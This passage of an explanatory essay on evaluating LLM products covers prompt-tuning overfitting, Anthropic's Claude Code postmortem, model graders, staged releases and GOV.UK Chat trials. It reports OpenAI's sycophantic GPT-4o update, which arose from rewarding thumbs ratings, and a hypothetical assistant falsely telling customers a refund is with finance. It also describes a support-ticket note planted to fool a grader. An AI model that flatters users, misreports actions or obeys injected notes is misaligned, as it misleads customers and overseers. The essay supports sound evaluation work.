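The experiments have other limits, most of which Commey acknowledges. The models were old and small, each case ran once, and the same person wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks. The original extraction prompt was a weak starting point because the models often wrapped the data in extra text that the checks rejected. The document checks tested for citation marks and expected words, so some of Qwen's failures may have been good answers in the wrong format. A missing citation mark is still a fault in an application whose interface turns citations into links.

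Newer models may be less fragile, but their prompt edits don't help much either. In *RLPE* (2026), models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 wrote prompts for several benchmarks, saw how the prompts performed, and revised them. The only gain of more than three points came from a small untrained model that started with weak prompts on one benchmark. A three-point gain is as hard to detect as a three-point loss, so a team with 100 cases that keeps every edit that seems to help is partly selecting edits that scored higher by chance.

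### Three faults that Claude Code's tests let through

Anthropic already had evaluation suites for Claude Code when the product's quality fell in spring 2026. It had started with narrow tests, for behaviour such as concision and file edits, and later added tests for more complex behaviour such as over-engineering. Anthropic's postmortem is useful because the three faults behind the decline got past the tests for different reasons.

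| Change | In use | What testing found before release | Why it went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits | Anthropic misjudged which its users would prefer |
| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Nothing wrong | The bug needed an unusual session, and two experiments hid it |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | No regression | The evaluations were not broad enough |

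The reasoning effort setting controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. Its evaluations had correctly found a small loss of quality. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and after five weeks the company reversed the change. With more test cases, Anthropic would have measured the loss more precisely, but it still wouldn't have known how much waiting users would accept to avoid it.

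The second change was meant to save money when someone returned to an old session. The program should have deleted the model's earlier reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn too. The change passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole program), automated verification and use by staff.

No number of short, fresh sessions could have found this bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even engineers who tried the public version missed it. A test would have needed to include the idle hour and use the same settings as affected users. Anthropic later ran its own review tool on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given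 all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The clearest failure of an evaluation suite involved the word limits. Anthropic tested them for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released them with Opus 4.7. During the later investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a technique called ablation. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

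Anthropic has not published how many cases that evaluation contains. If it contains a few hundred, a 3% drop could easily have gone unnoticed the first time or appeared by chance the second time. Testing many prompt lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops by chance. This drop is more believable because it appeared with two models and users had already complained. Removing two sentences from the prompt also had little downside for the company.

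The faults were harder to find because they overlapped. For almost two weeks, some users had both lower effort and the deletion bug while others had only lower effort, and complaints looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also promises a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might trade quality for something else.

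### When a score doesn't show what to fix

Anthropic could undo its prompt change because it had traced the drop to particular lines. Many teams get a bad score but can't trace it to a cause, which is the main part of the results-actionability gap that van der Maden and colleagues reported. One interviewee said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to act on if you don't know what caused it. Another asked, "Which dials do I change?" when faced with all the settings that might be responsible.

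In older machine-learning products, a bad result often had a standard remedy, such as retraining the model on newer data. LLM applications have no such remedy because their parts interact. One interviewee described a fault caused by a combination of six components, which took a separate set of tests to find. When teams find such faults late, they may release the product anyway and promise to fix them afterwards. The same interviewee said that teams then get stuck with known faults that nobody will pay to fix.

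The retailer can avoid some of this by scoring the assistant's individual steps as well as its final answer. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the return period is 30 days. A separate check records whether the search step found the current policy. If it found the old one, the team should look at the document index. If it found the current one, the model had the right information but didn't use it, so the team should look at the prompt or the model. *AI Evals* recommends testing the search step by itself for this reason, for example by measuring the share of relevant documents it finds.

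One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees used a method from safety engineering. The interviewee's team listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent, turned them into requirements, and tied every test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken. This helps a team decide how urgent the problem is, though the team may still have to search for the component at fault.

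Van der Maden and colleagues also recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. Sometimes two instructions do harm only in combination, as may have happened at Anthropic, which blamed the word limits together with other prompt changes. Removing either instruction from the full prompt would then bring the score back up, but adding each one alone to a bare prompt would not reveal the problem. A team that removes twenty harmless lines in turn, testing each at the 5% significance level, should still expect about one false alarm, so it needs to confirm on new test cases any line that seems harmful.

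These recommendations come from what the more successful teams in the interviews did, and nobody has measured how much they help. Even if an organisation knows which component is at fault, it still has to make any decisions it has avoided, such as what score would delay a release.

### Keeping the suite useful

A suite goes out of date as the product changes. When the retailer shortened its return period, correct answers began to fail any case whose expected answer was "30 days". A hurried developer might then change the assistant to give the old answer again. The retailer can reduce this risk by recording which policy each case depends on and reviewing those cases whenever the policy changes. Anthropic found that upkeep worked best when a dedicated team ran the shared software and the people closest to each product wrote most of the cases.

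Customers' questions change too, so a suite that nobody updates will gradually cover fewer of them. *AI Evals* suggests reading at least 100 new transcripts every two to four weeks, with a smaller weekly look at odd ones, such as very long conversations. Adding new cases to the suite makes the latest score hard to compare with last month's. To check whether the assistant has improved, the retailer can also run last month's version on the new suite.

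A suite can also become too easy. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single attempts at coding tasks and missed the model's gains on longer work. Qodo then built a harder suite. *AI Evals* warns that a team passing all its tests probably isn't challenging its system enough, and that a 70% pass rate may be more informative. This is good advice for cases meant to guide improvement, but cases that check whether existing features such as refunds still work should pass nearly every time. Anthropic keeps the two kinds in separate suites, and moves a case from the first to the second once the agent passes it reliably.

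A test suite's score can improve when the product hasn't. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a prompt on 100 cases, and any two versions get different results on 10% of them. The best of the 20 will score about four points above average by luck alone. The developer will keep that version, and the four points will disappear when customers start using it. Adding an instruction for each failed case makes this worse. The assistant may then correctly refund a discounted bundle that contains a kettle but still get the refund wrong when the bundle contains a toaster.

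Developers usually guard against overfitting by leaving some cases out of the tuning. *AI Evals* describes this method for adjusting a model grader, with one group of examples for development and another for a single final test, and the method works equally well for a system prompt. If the score is much lower on the reserved cases, the developer has probably tuned the prompt too closely to the others, although with small groups the gap may be due to chance. Once a team has used the reserved cases to choose between versions, those cases have influenced the product, and the team needs new ones from recent conversations.

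## Using a language model to grade the outputs

Code can check whether a retailer's payment system sent a £30 refund, but it can't tell whether the reply sounded cold. People can judge tone, but slowly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), reviewers who scored retail and telecom support conversations in detail each got through only 10 to 15 a day. At that pace, a suite of 100 cases run eight times each would take one reviewer at least 53 working days. A model grader is much faster, but the team has to find out how often it is wrong.

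### What a grader receives and returns

A grader is an ordinary call to a language model. The developer writes a prompt containing a rubric (the rule for judging) and the form the verdict should take. Under a retailer's rubric for tone, for example, a reply might fail if it quotes policy before acknowledging the customer's problem. A program inserts the customer's message and the assistant's reply, sends the completed prompt to the model, and counts the verdicts.

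According to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake is to make one grader look for too many kinds of error. The guide recommends using a separate grader for each kind and giving it only the parts of the transcript it needs, because irrelevant text can make its verdicts worse. For example, a grader that checks tone needs the message and the reply, while one that looks for false refund promises also needs the payment record.

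Some graders return a number instead of a pass or fail, and the number can be hard to interpret. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two graders, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with experts who rated the fluency of 1,600 summaries. The typical expert rating was 5 out of 5 for 86% of the summaries, so a program that always answered 5 would have matched the experts on 86%. Gemma 3 matched them on only 13% and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, usually because the graders gave lower scores. The graders' unrounded scores still rose modestly with the experts' ratings, so they contained some information about which summaries were better.

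A grader can also compare two answers and pick the better one. This helps a team choose between two prompts, but the better answer may still be unacceptable, for example if both promise a refund that never arrives.

### Standards that change during grading

Teams check a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's, but people's standards can change as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this "criteria drift". In the study, nine people who build LLM products used a tool to write automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. The tool suggested criteria and wrote several versions of each check, some as code and some as grader prompts. Meanwhile, the participant marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool selected the version that best matched those marks.

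Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. One of them admitted giving some bad marks only to be consistent with earlier ones.

Participants could mean different things by even a simple rule. They all wanted to exclude hashtags, but one would accept "Nike" taken from "#Nike" and another would not. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag symbol and so suited only the first.

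The participants had volunteered because the problem interested them, and they had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their standards might have settled with more time. The researchers doubt this because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt could start the process again.

Criteria drift can make a good grader look bad. Suppose the retailer's consumer lawyer at first fails every refusal that doesn't cite the policy, then relaxes this rule after labeling sixty replies. A grader that follows the relaxed rule will disagree with some of the early labels. *AI Evals* advises relabeling the affected examples whenever the rubric changes.

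### Checking a grader against human labels

Once the rubric has stopped changing, *AI Evals* recommends that a trusted expert label 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure. The team can put 10–20% of them in the grader's prompt, use about half of the rest to improve the prompt, and keep the other half for one final test. Each half should contain 30 to 50 good answers and as many bad ones.

Two rates describe how well the grader performs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the grader passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that it passes. (*AI Evals* instead uses "positive" to mean that an error is present.) Suppose the retailer's final test has 40 good answers and 40 bad ones, and the grader passes 38 of the good and 12 of the bad. Its TPR is 95% and its FPR is 30%. With only 40 bad answers, the true FPR could be from about 18%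 to 45%.

### How grading errors distort the pass rate

If *p* is the true pass rate and *q* is the rate the grader reports, then on average:

*q* = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

For the retailer's grader, this gives:

| True pass rate | Good answers passed, per 100 answers | Bad answers passed, per 100 answers | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5 | 15 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 66.5 | 9 | 75.5% |
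| 80% | 76 | 6 | 82% |
| 95% | 90.25 | 1.5 | 91.75% |

The grader overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below about 86% and understates it when the true rate is higher. The reported rate also moves by only 0.65 points (TPR − FPR) for each point of change in the true rate, so an improvement from 70% to 80% shows up as a rise of 6.5 points.

Smaller differences take more cases to detect. The fall from 80% to 77% in the previous section would appear as a fall from 82% to about 80%. If the team tested each version on separate cases, it would need about 6,300 cases per version instead of 2,940.

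Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

A reported 75.5% becomes (0.755 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 70%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

The corrected figure is only as precise as the human labels behind it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance:

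[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *p*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here *n* is the number of answers graded by the model alone, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human-labelled set. With 1,000 graded answers and the retailer's 80 labels, the estimate is 70% plus or minus about 11 points. If the lawyer had labelled 80 random conversations and counted the good ones, the margin would have been about 10 points. Grading an unlimited number of answers would reduce the margin on the model-based estimate only to about 10 points.

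Adding a model's grades to human labels has sometimes made estimates only slightly more precise, or no more precise at all. In *The RAT* (2026), adding 5,000 model-graded samples to 200 human-labelled ones narrowed a confidence interval only from 9.4 points to 8.0, because the grader passed many bad answers. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. None would have given a more precise estimate than using the human labels directly, although a grader did give one on an easier benchmark.

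A grader therefore saves work mainly when a team can reuse its own labels. The retailer might label 80 answers once and then use the grader to test twenty prompt edits, instead of having a person read a new batch of answers for each one. This works only if the grader's error rates stay the same across edits.

### When the correction fails

The formula requires TPR to be higher than FPR, and it becomes unstable when the two are close. If a grader passes 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, an error of one percentage point in *q* moves the corrected figure by ten points.

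Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the pass rate changes after calibration, provided that TPR and FPR do not. But these rates may well change when the mix of errors does. Suppose half the retailer's bad answers give the old return period, which the grader passes 10% of the time, and half make false refund promises, which it passes 50% of the time. The overall FPR is 30%. The team then fixes the return period errors, raising the true pass rate from 70% to 85%. Only false promises remain among the bad answers, so the FPR rises to 50% and the grader passes 88.25% of all answers. Correcting that figure with the old FPR gives 89.6%, which is further from the true 85% than the uncorrected figure.

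A grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades, so correcting every model's score with the same rates can make a comparison less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of two graders put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened that false gap to 33 points with one grader and 22 with the other. The graders could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate was 0.09 and 0.18), but did much better with Qwen 2.5's (0.38 and 0.53).

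Fiedler got better results from a method that uses fresh human labels for each model. It takes the pass rate that people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the grader's pass rate on all the answers and its pass rate on that sample. The fraction is smaller when the grader is worse. On the biology questions, this method put the right model ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

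These were old models, and the graders had to judge answers to hard exam questions. A narrow question about refunds may cause fewer problems, but the retailer should still label some new answers whenever it changes the model or makes an edit that alters the style of the replies.

### How well current graders agree with people

Raw agreement can mislead when almost all answers are good. If 95% are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, while the grader that passes everything would get 0. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a case of high agreement with a kappa of 0, because one rater had given every response the same label. The researchers therefore also looked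 at the individual disagreements.

Agreement varies widely between tasks. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about policy, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked whether replies broke particular rules, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) scored factual recall, and *InsightPro* (2026) rated research ideas.

| Study | What the grader judged | Agreement with people | People's agreement with one another |
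|---|---|---|---|
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Whether policy answers were correct | Kappa 0.14 | – |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Whether they stuck to the retrieved text | Kappa 0.40 | – |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a reply broke a given rule | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | Factual recall | 90–93%, kappa 0.82–0.88 | – |
| *InsightPro* | Quality of research ideas | Correlation 0.59 | Correlation 0.57 |

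The lowest figure comes from the product most like the retailer's assistant. The grader, GPT-5.4, gave an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave 1.24. The grader may have scored higher because it received the same retrieved passages as the assistant it was grading. If the search step finds the wrong passage, an answer can match that passage and still be wrong.

Singh and colleagues also got discouraging results when they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 grade 242 customer service conversations. The models' scores were close to people's on how efficiently the agent used its turns, but the models rated the user's experience about twice as high as people did. On two safety measures for telecom calls, people's scores were three to six times as high as the models'. The researchers, who work at the company Sprinklr, compared average scores, so the models and people could have disagreed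 about individual conversations even where their averages were close.

A grader did much better on a narrower customer-service task. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), GPT-4o checked 522 case summaries against three yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the summary recorded what the agent had promised. It agreed with an expert auditor more closely than ordinary human annotators did on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times as fast.

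Evidence from medicine suggests that a model that grades one task well may not grade another well. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee et al., 2026) compared grades from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with physicians' grades on five clinical tasks. On three tasks, the best model for the task agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, but on the other two it agreed less well. On one task, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, while the other two models did so 30% of the time or less. Claude was the harshest of the three on one set of cases and the most lenient on another.

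Buckley and colleagues tried to improve an open model's grading, but better prompting didn't reliably help. Adding five scored examples to the prompt lowered the model's agreement on one task from 76% to 67%. Training it further on 2 to 46 cases per task raised agreement on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points.

Combining several graders may not help much. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models vote on the safety of replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The vote's agreement with the human consensus was 0.74 (kappa), compared with 0.75 for the best single model. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97, so the overall figure is a poor guide to agreement on any one of them.

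### Order, length and a model's own style

A grader may respond to things unrelated to quality. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier findings that the order of the options can consistently sway a model's choice. A team can show the grader each pair in both orders, as Itzhak and colleagues did, and count a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of grading calls.

Lee and colleagues mention length and style as other possible influences. If the retailer's friendlier prompt produces longer replies and the grader tends to give long replies higher scores, the score will rise even if the replies don't serve customers any better. The team can check for this by measuring TPR and FPR separately for short and long replies.

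A model might also favour answers like its own. Buckley and colleagues looked for this on four of their tasks and found no systematic preference. *AI Evals* says it is usually fine to use the same model for the product and the grader, as long as the grader's verdicts match human labels.

Answers written by models may be harder for a language model to grade than answers written by people. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal problems, GPT-5.4-mini graded human-written answers well enough to stand in for an expert, but not model-written ones. Its correlation with the expert on whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 for human-written answers to 0.62 for model-written ones. Deployers grade model-written answers, so they should calibrate the grader on those too.

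### Combining graders with people

In the *Measuring Agents in Production* case studies, every team that used a grader also had people review outputs. The grader gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

Suppose the retailer's grader marks 2% of the month's 100,000 conversations as uncertain. At two minutes each, experts would need about 67 hours to read those 2,000 conversations. If they also read 300 of the other 98,000 and found nothing wrong, up to 1% of that group, or 980, could still be bad.

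The random sample matters because a grader can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If its rubric still gives the old return period, it will pass the old answer with high confidence. The sample also helps the team keep its TPR and FPR estimates up to date, if the team weights the two groups by their share of traffic. Using only the uncertain cases would probably make the grader look worse than it is.

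How much manual work a language model saves depends on the task. According to *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a 2025 study by Ahmed and colleagues found that models could replace 9–33% of manual labelling in software engineering if people used the models' confidence to decide which cases to give to the models. Agreement between raters did not change significantly.

### Whether to rely on a grader

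The argument for model graders is strongest when the question is narrow and the outputs would otherwise go unreviewed. Few teams can pay people to read hundreds of conversations after every prompt edit, and a grader with known error rates can at least detect a large drop in quality. Human reviewers may also start to skim when they get tired, while a grader can apply the same rubric to every case.

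One interviewee in van der Maden and colleagues' study, whose team tied every test to a product requirement, rejected graders as an untraceable "black box". A grader's verdict can't be traced to a requirement in the same way. Asking the grader for a reason may help a reviewer, but the reason it gives may not be what produced the verdict. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study also found graders harder to trust than code-based checks, partly because they could read and edit the code.

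Measured error rates partly address this objection. The team can use them to see how often the grader is wrong, but not why it gave a particular reply a failing grade. The retailer can accept that for a tone score it tracks from month to month, but an unexplained grade would be a poor basis for blocking a customer's refund.

When a failure is rare, a grader's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures it finds. The bundle error, for example, affects ten conversations a month. A grader that catches 70% of bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of good ones would flag seven of those ten, along with about 5,000 good answers. The team could reduce the false alarms by grading only conversations that involve both a gift card and a discounted bundle.

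### Failures a grader inherits from its rubric

A grader checks outputs against its rubric, so it is likely to miss failures that the rubric's author overlooked. With an out-of-date rubric, it will pass a consistent error such as quoting the old return period. If the criterion is whether the customer seems satisfied, the grader will give high marks to flattery and to the false claim that a refund is with the finance department. If the rubric covers only accuracy, the grader will pass the accurate explanation of refund times that customers misread.

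The grader's inputs also affect which errors it catches. A grader that receives only the last exchange can't detect that the assistant has forgotten something from an earlier message, and one without the payment record may accept the assistant's claim of a refund that never happened. If an attacker adds a note to a support ticket claiming that staff have agreed to a refund, a grader that reads the ticket may also accept the claim, unless the rubric specifies which sources can authorise a refund.

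## Staff use, small live trials and gradual release

Users can run into failures that the people who wrote the grading rubrics did not foresee. Most teams give access to a few people at a time, starting with their own employees.

In staff use, employees rely on the product for real tasks. The retailer's staff could return their own kettles through the assistant. Employees report faults more readily than customers do, and engineers can look at the conversation straight away. But employees know how the product works and tend to phrase requests in the company's terms. They may also be running a different version from customers, which is partly why Anthropic's staff missed the idle-session bug in Claude Code.

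In an opt-in trial, people from outside the company volunteer or accept an invitation to take part. They bring real problems, and because they know they are testing something, the team can interview them afterwards. The trial measures the behavior and opinions of people who are willing to take part, so it will probably miss customers who are unlikely to sign up, such as someone angry about a broken kettle.

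An A/B test randomly assigns customers to the old or new version, so the two groups are alike on average. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the new version is the cause. The test can only measure differences in what the team records.

A gradual release mainly limits the damage if something is wrong. The team watches error rates, complaints and refund totals before it widens the new version's share of traffic. At 1% of traffic, the retailer's new version would handle about 33 conversations a day. If it gives the old return period in one conversation out of twenty, it will make one or two mistakes a day, and somebody may complain within the week. The bundle error would occur about once in 300 days. A few days without problems at 1% are therefore almost no evidence that the new version is free of rare faults. Anthropic's initial release to a small group also failed to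 reveal its infrastructure bugs in 2025.

### What an A/B test leaves out

Suppose the retailer tries a friendlier system prompt on half its customers for a month and compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If customers rate 2% of conversations, each version collects about 1,000 ratings. If 80% of ratings are positive, that is enough to detect a change of about five percentage points most of the time. Smaller changes will probably be hard to distinguish from random variation.

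A larger sample would not help if the ratings measure the wrong thing. Suppose the friendlier version, instead of refusing a refund, falsely tells customers that the request is with the finance department. Customers prefer this to a refusal, so the ratings go up, and they don't expect the money for about a week. A team that ends the test after three days will see the higher ratings but miss the anger when the money doesn't arrive.

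Running the test for longer helps only if the team records something that reveals the problem, such as customers who get in touch again within two weeks, or promised refunds with no matching payment. The team also has to keep each customer on the same version across conversations. Otherwise, a customer who was wrongly promised a refund may come back angry, be assigned to the honest version, and have the complaint counted against it.

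Averages can hide harm as well. If a chatbot makes 99 people slightly happier and talks the hundredth into a reckless decision, average satisfaction rises. Some harms, such as coming to depend on a chatbot for emotional support, build up over months, so a two-week test will miss them.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually informative because the update went through several kinds of testing and most of the results were good.

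OpenAI lists its checks at the time in this order:

1. Offline evaluations scored the model on stored sets of cases covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
2. Experienced model designers spent a significant amount of time talking to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, but also relied on taste.
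3. Safety evaluations looked mostly at what a malicious user could do with the model, and also at its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A bad result here could block a launch. Tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception mainly tracked progress. Models that might be at the frontier also got tests for severe risks, such as helping to make bioweapons, and red teaming.
4. A small A/B test compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

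The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory from earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In reinforcement learning, reward signals rate the model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. To use the feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

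The A/B test therefore measured the same thumbs ratings that were rewarded in training. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training makes the model more likely to agree with users, and the higher ratings then look like an improvement in the test. An A/B test can't independently check a model that has been trained to do well on the same measure.

Combining the changes explains how the fault arose better than why it reached users, because OpenAI evaluated the combined model as well as the separate changes. The more direct reason is that no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks.

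The designers who tried the model by hand didn't mention sycophancy either. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these doubts against the good results from the evaluations and the A/B test. It launched the model, mainly because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

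The release began on Thursday, April 24 and was complete the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday, April 28 it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the problem any sooner, since a small group had already used the model in the A/B test and the chosen metrics had looked fine.

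OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with deception, personality or other behaviour, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. For some updates, it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch, which suits these problems because volunteers can explain what bothers them. It also promised to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

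### Whether a tester's doubt should stop a release

Willison (2025), commenting on the postmortem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, suggests that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting its evaluations and A/B tests overrule testers' vibe checks. One argument for giving testers more power is that when a metric and an experienced tester disagree, the metric may not cover what the tester has seen. Delaying an update also usually does less harm than giving a bad one to everyone, especially if the old version works.

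The argument against acting on testers' vague doubts is that these doubts seem much more convincing in hindsight than they did at the time. People who talk to a new model for hours will nearly always find something odd about it. A comment like "It feels slightly off" doesn't identify a fault, so nobody can say what would have to change to resolve it.

How much this matters depends on how often testers are wrong. In an invented example, 100 updates have all passed their measured tests, but ten have a serious hidden fault. Testers raise doubts about six of the ten faulty updates and 27 of the 90 good ones. If every doubt blocks a release, the company holds back 27 good updates to stop six bad ones. The rule is still worth having if releasing one bad update does more than 4.5 times (27/6) as much harm as holding back one good one. That may well be true of a model that people consult about their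 health and their marriages. The retailer might choose to release an update despite a doubt about the assistant's greeting.

OpenAI didn't publish how often its testers had worried about updates that turned out well. It may not have had enough cases to know, since it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

A team can also let a tester's doubt delay a release without vetoing it, so that false alarms do much less harm. The tester finds two or three conversations that show what feels wrong, and colleagues compare the old and new versions on similar requests without knowing which is which. If they see the same problem, the team writes test cases for it. At OpenAI, testers might have refined "the tone has changed" into "it praises a plan that it used to question", which an evaluation can measure. The company could also have left the thumbs signal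 out of the update and released the rest.

That procedure needs a deadline, so that a vague objection can't hold up an update indefinitely, and someone with the authority to enforce the delay. Without that authority, the team will overrule its testers as OpenAI did, because a positive A/B result is easier to defend than a feeling. I think the missing sycophancy test was a bigger mistake than overruling the testers, because a test would have given OpenAI a measurement to weigh against its other results. But nobody can write a test for every fault in advance, and the testers' unease was the only sign OpenAI had that a test was missing.

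### How GOV.UK Chat widened its trials

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) took more than two years to bring its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, from a first prototype to the public, and published results along the way. The chatbot answers questions using guidance from the government's website. A wrong answer could lead someone to miss a tax deadline or miss out on a benefit.

| Stage | Who used it | A problem or result | What GDS did next |
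|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, late 2023 | Staff, then a dozen users, then 1,000 invited users | Accuracy was too low for GOV.UK | Kept access limited and reworked the system |
| Website pilot | 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions | Some unclear questions got no answer | Let the chatbot ask what the user meant |
| App pilot | 641 users, who asked 2,670 questions in four weeks | Users wanted faster answers | Decided to open it to all users of the app |
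| Launch without publicity, from March 26, 2026 | More than 7,800 people, who asked more than 15,000 questions | Performance matched the recent pilot | Announced it on May 14 |

Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the 2023 experiment had five phases, each lasting a couple of weeks. The first three were internal and included red teaming by colleagues from across government. After the final phase, nearly 70% of the 157 people surveyed found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But experts who checked a sample of answers found that accuracy fell short of the site's standard and that there were a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The survey alone would have given GDS a fairly good case for launching.

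Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users trusted the chatbot too much because it carried the government's name. They believed that an answer from GOV.UK could not be wrong, or that they would spot any mistake. Such users will rate a wrong answer as useful, so developers can't detect the error from their ratings. GDS changed the introductory screens to explain that the chatbot could state false information confidently.

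In November 2024, Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) announced a pilot for people who use GOV.UK to run a business. The team had completed two public pilots by March 2026, and Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes both. For the website pilot, researchers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each, and had another 15 people keep a diary for a week. For the app pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions that the chatbot was meant to handle.

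The accuracy score rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS credits both its own data scientists and better models from outside, so the rise doesn't show how much any one change helped. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, and many of the failures were answers that covered only part of the question. At 90%, about one answer in ten still falls short in some way.

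In the later survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023. The app study had only 45 survey responses, so the true share who found it useful could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%, and the two surveys reached different kinds of people. These figures don't prove that users failed to notice the better answers, but they illustrate why GDS needed experts to measure accuracy separately.

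Users also made 508 attempts to get the chatbot to say something inappropriate or harmful, about one for every 50 questions, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. This is reassuring about the tricks people tried, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker who learns from each failure. The count also would not include any attack that nobody recognised.

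Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds because GDS had chosen accuracy over speed. In a study of 144 people, satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. Users also liked one remedy, which is to show the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. But Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that one of the chatbot's safeguards checks the answer after the model has generated it, so showing text early would mean redesigning some of the safeguards. If GDS had compared the two designs only on satisfaction, showing text early would probably have scored higher, despite being riskier.

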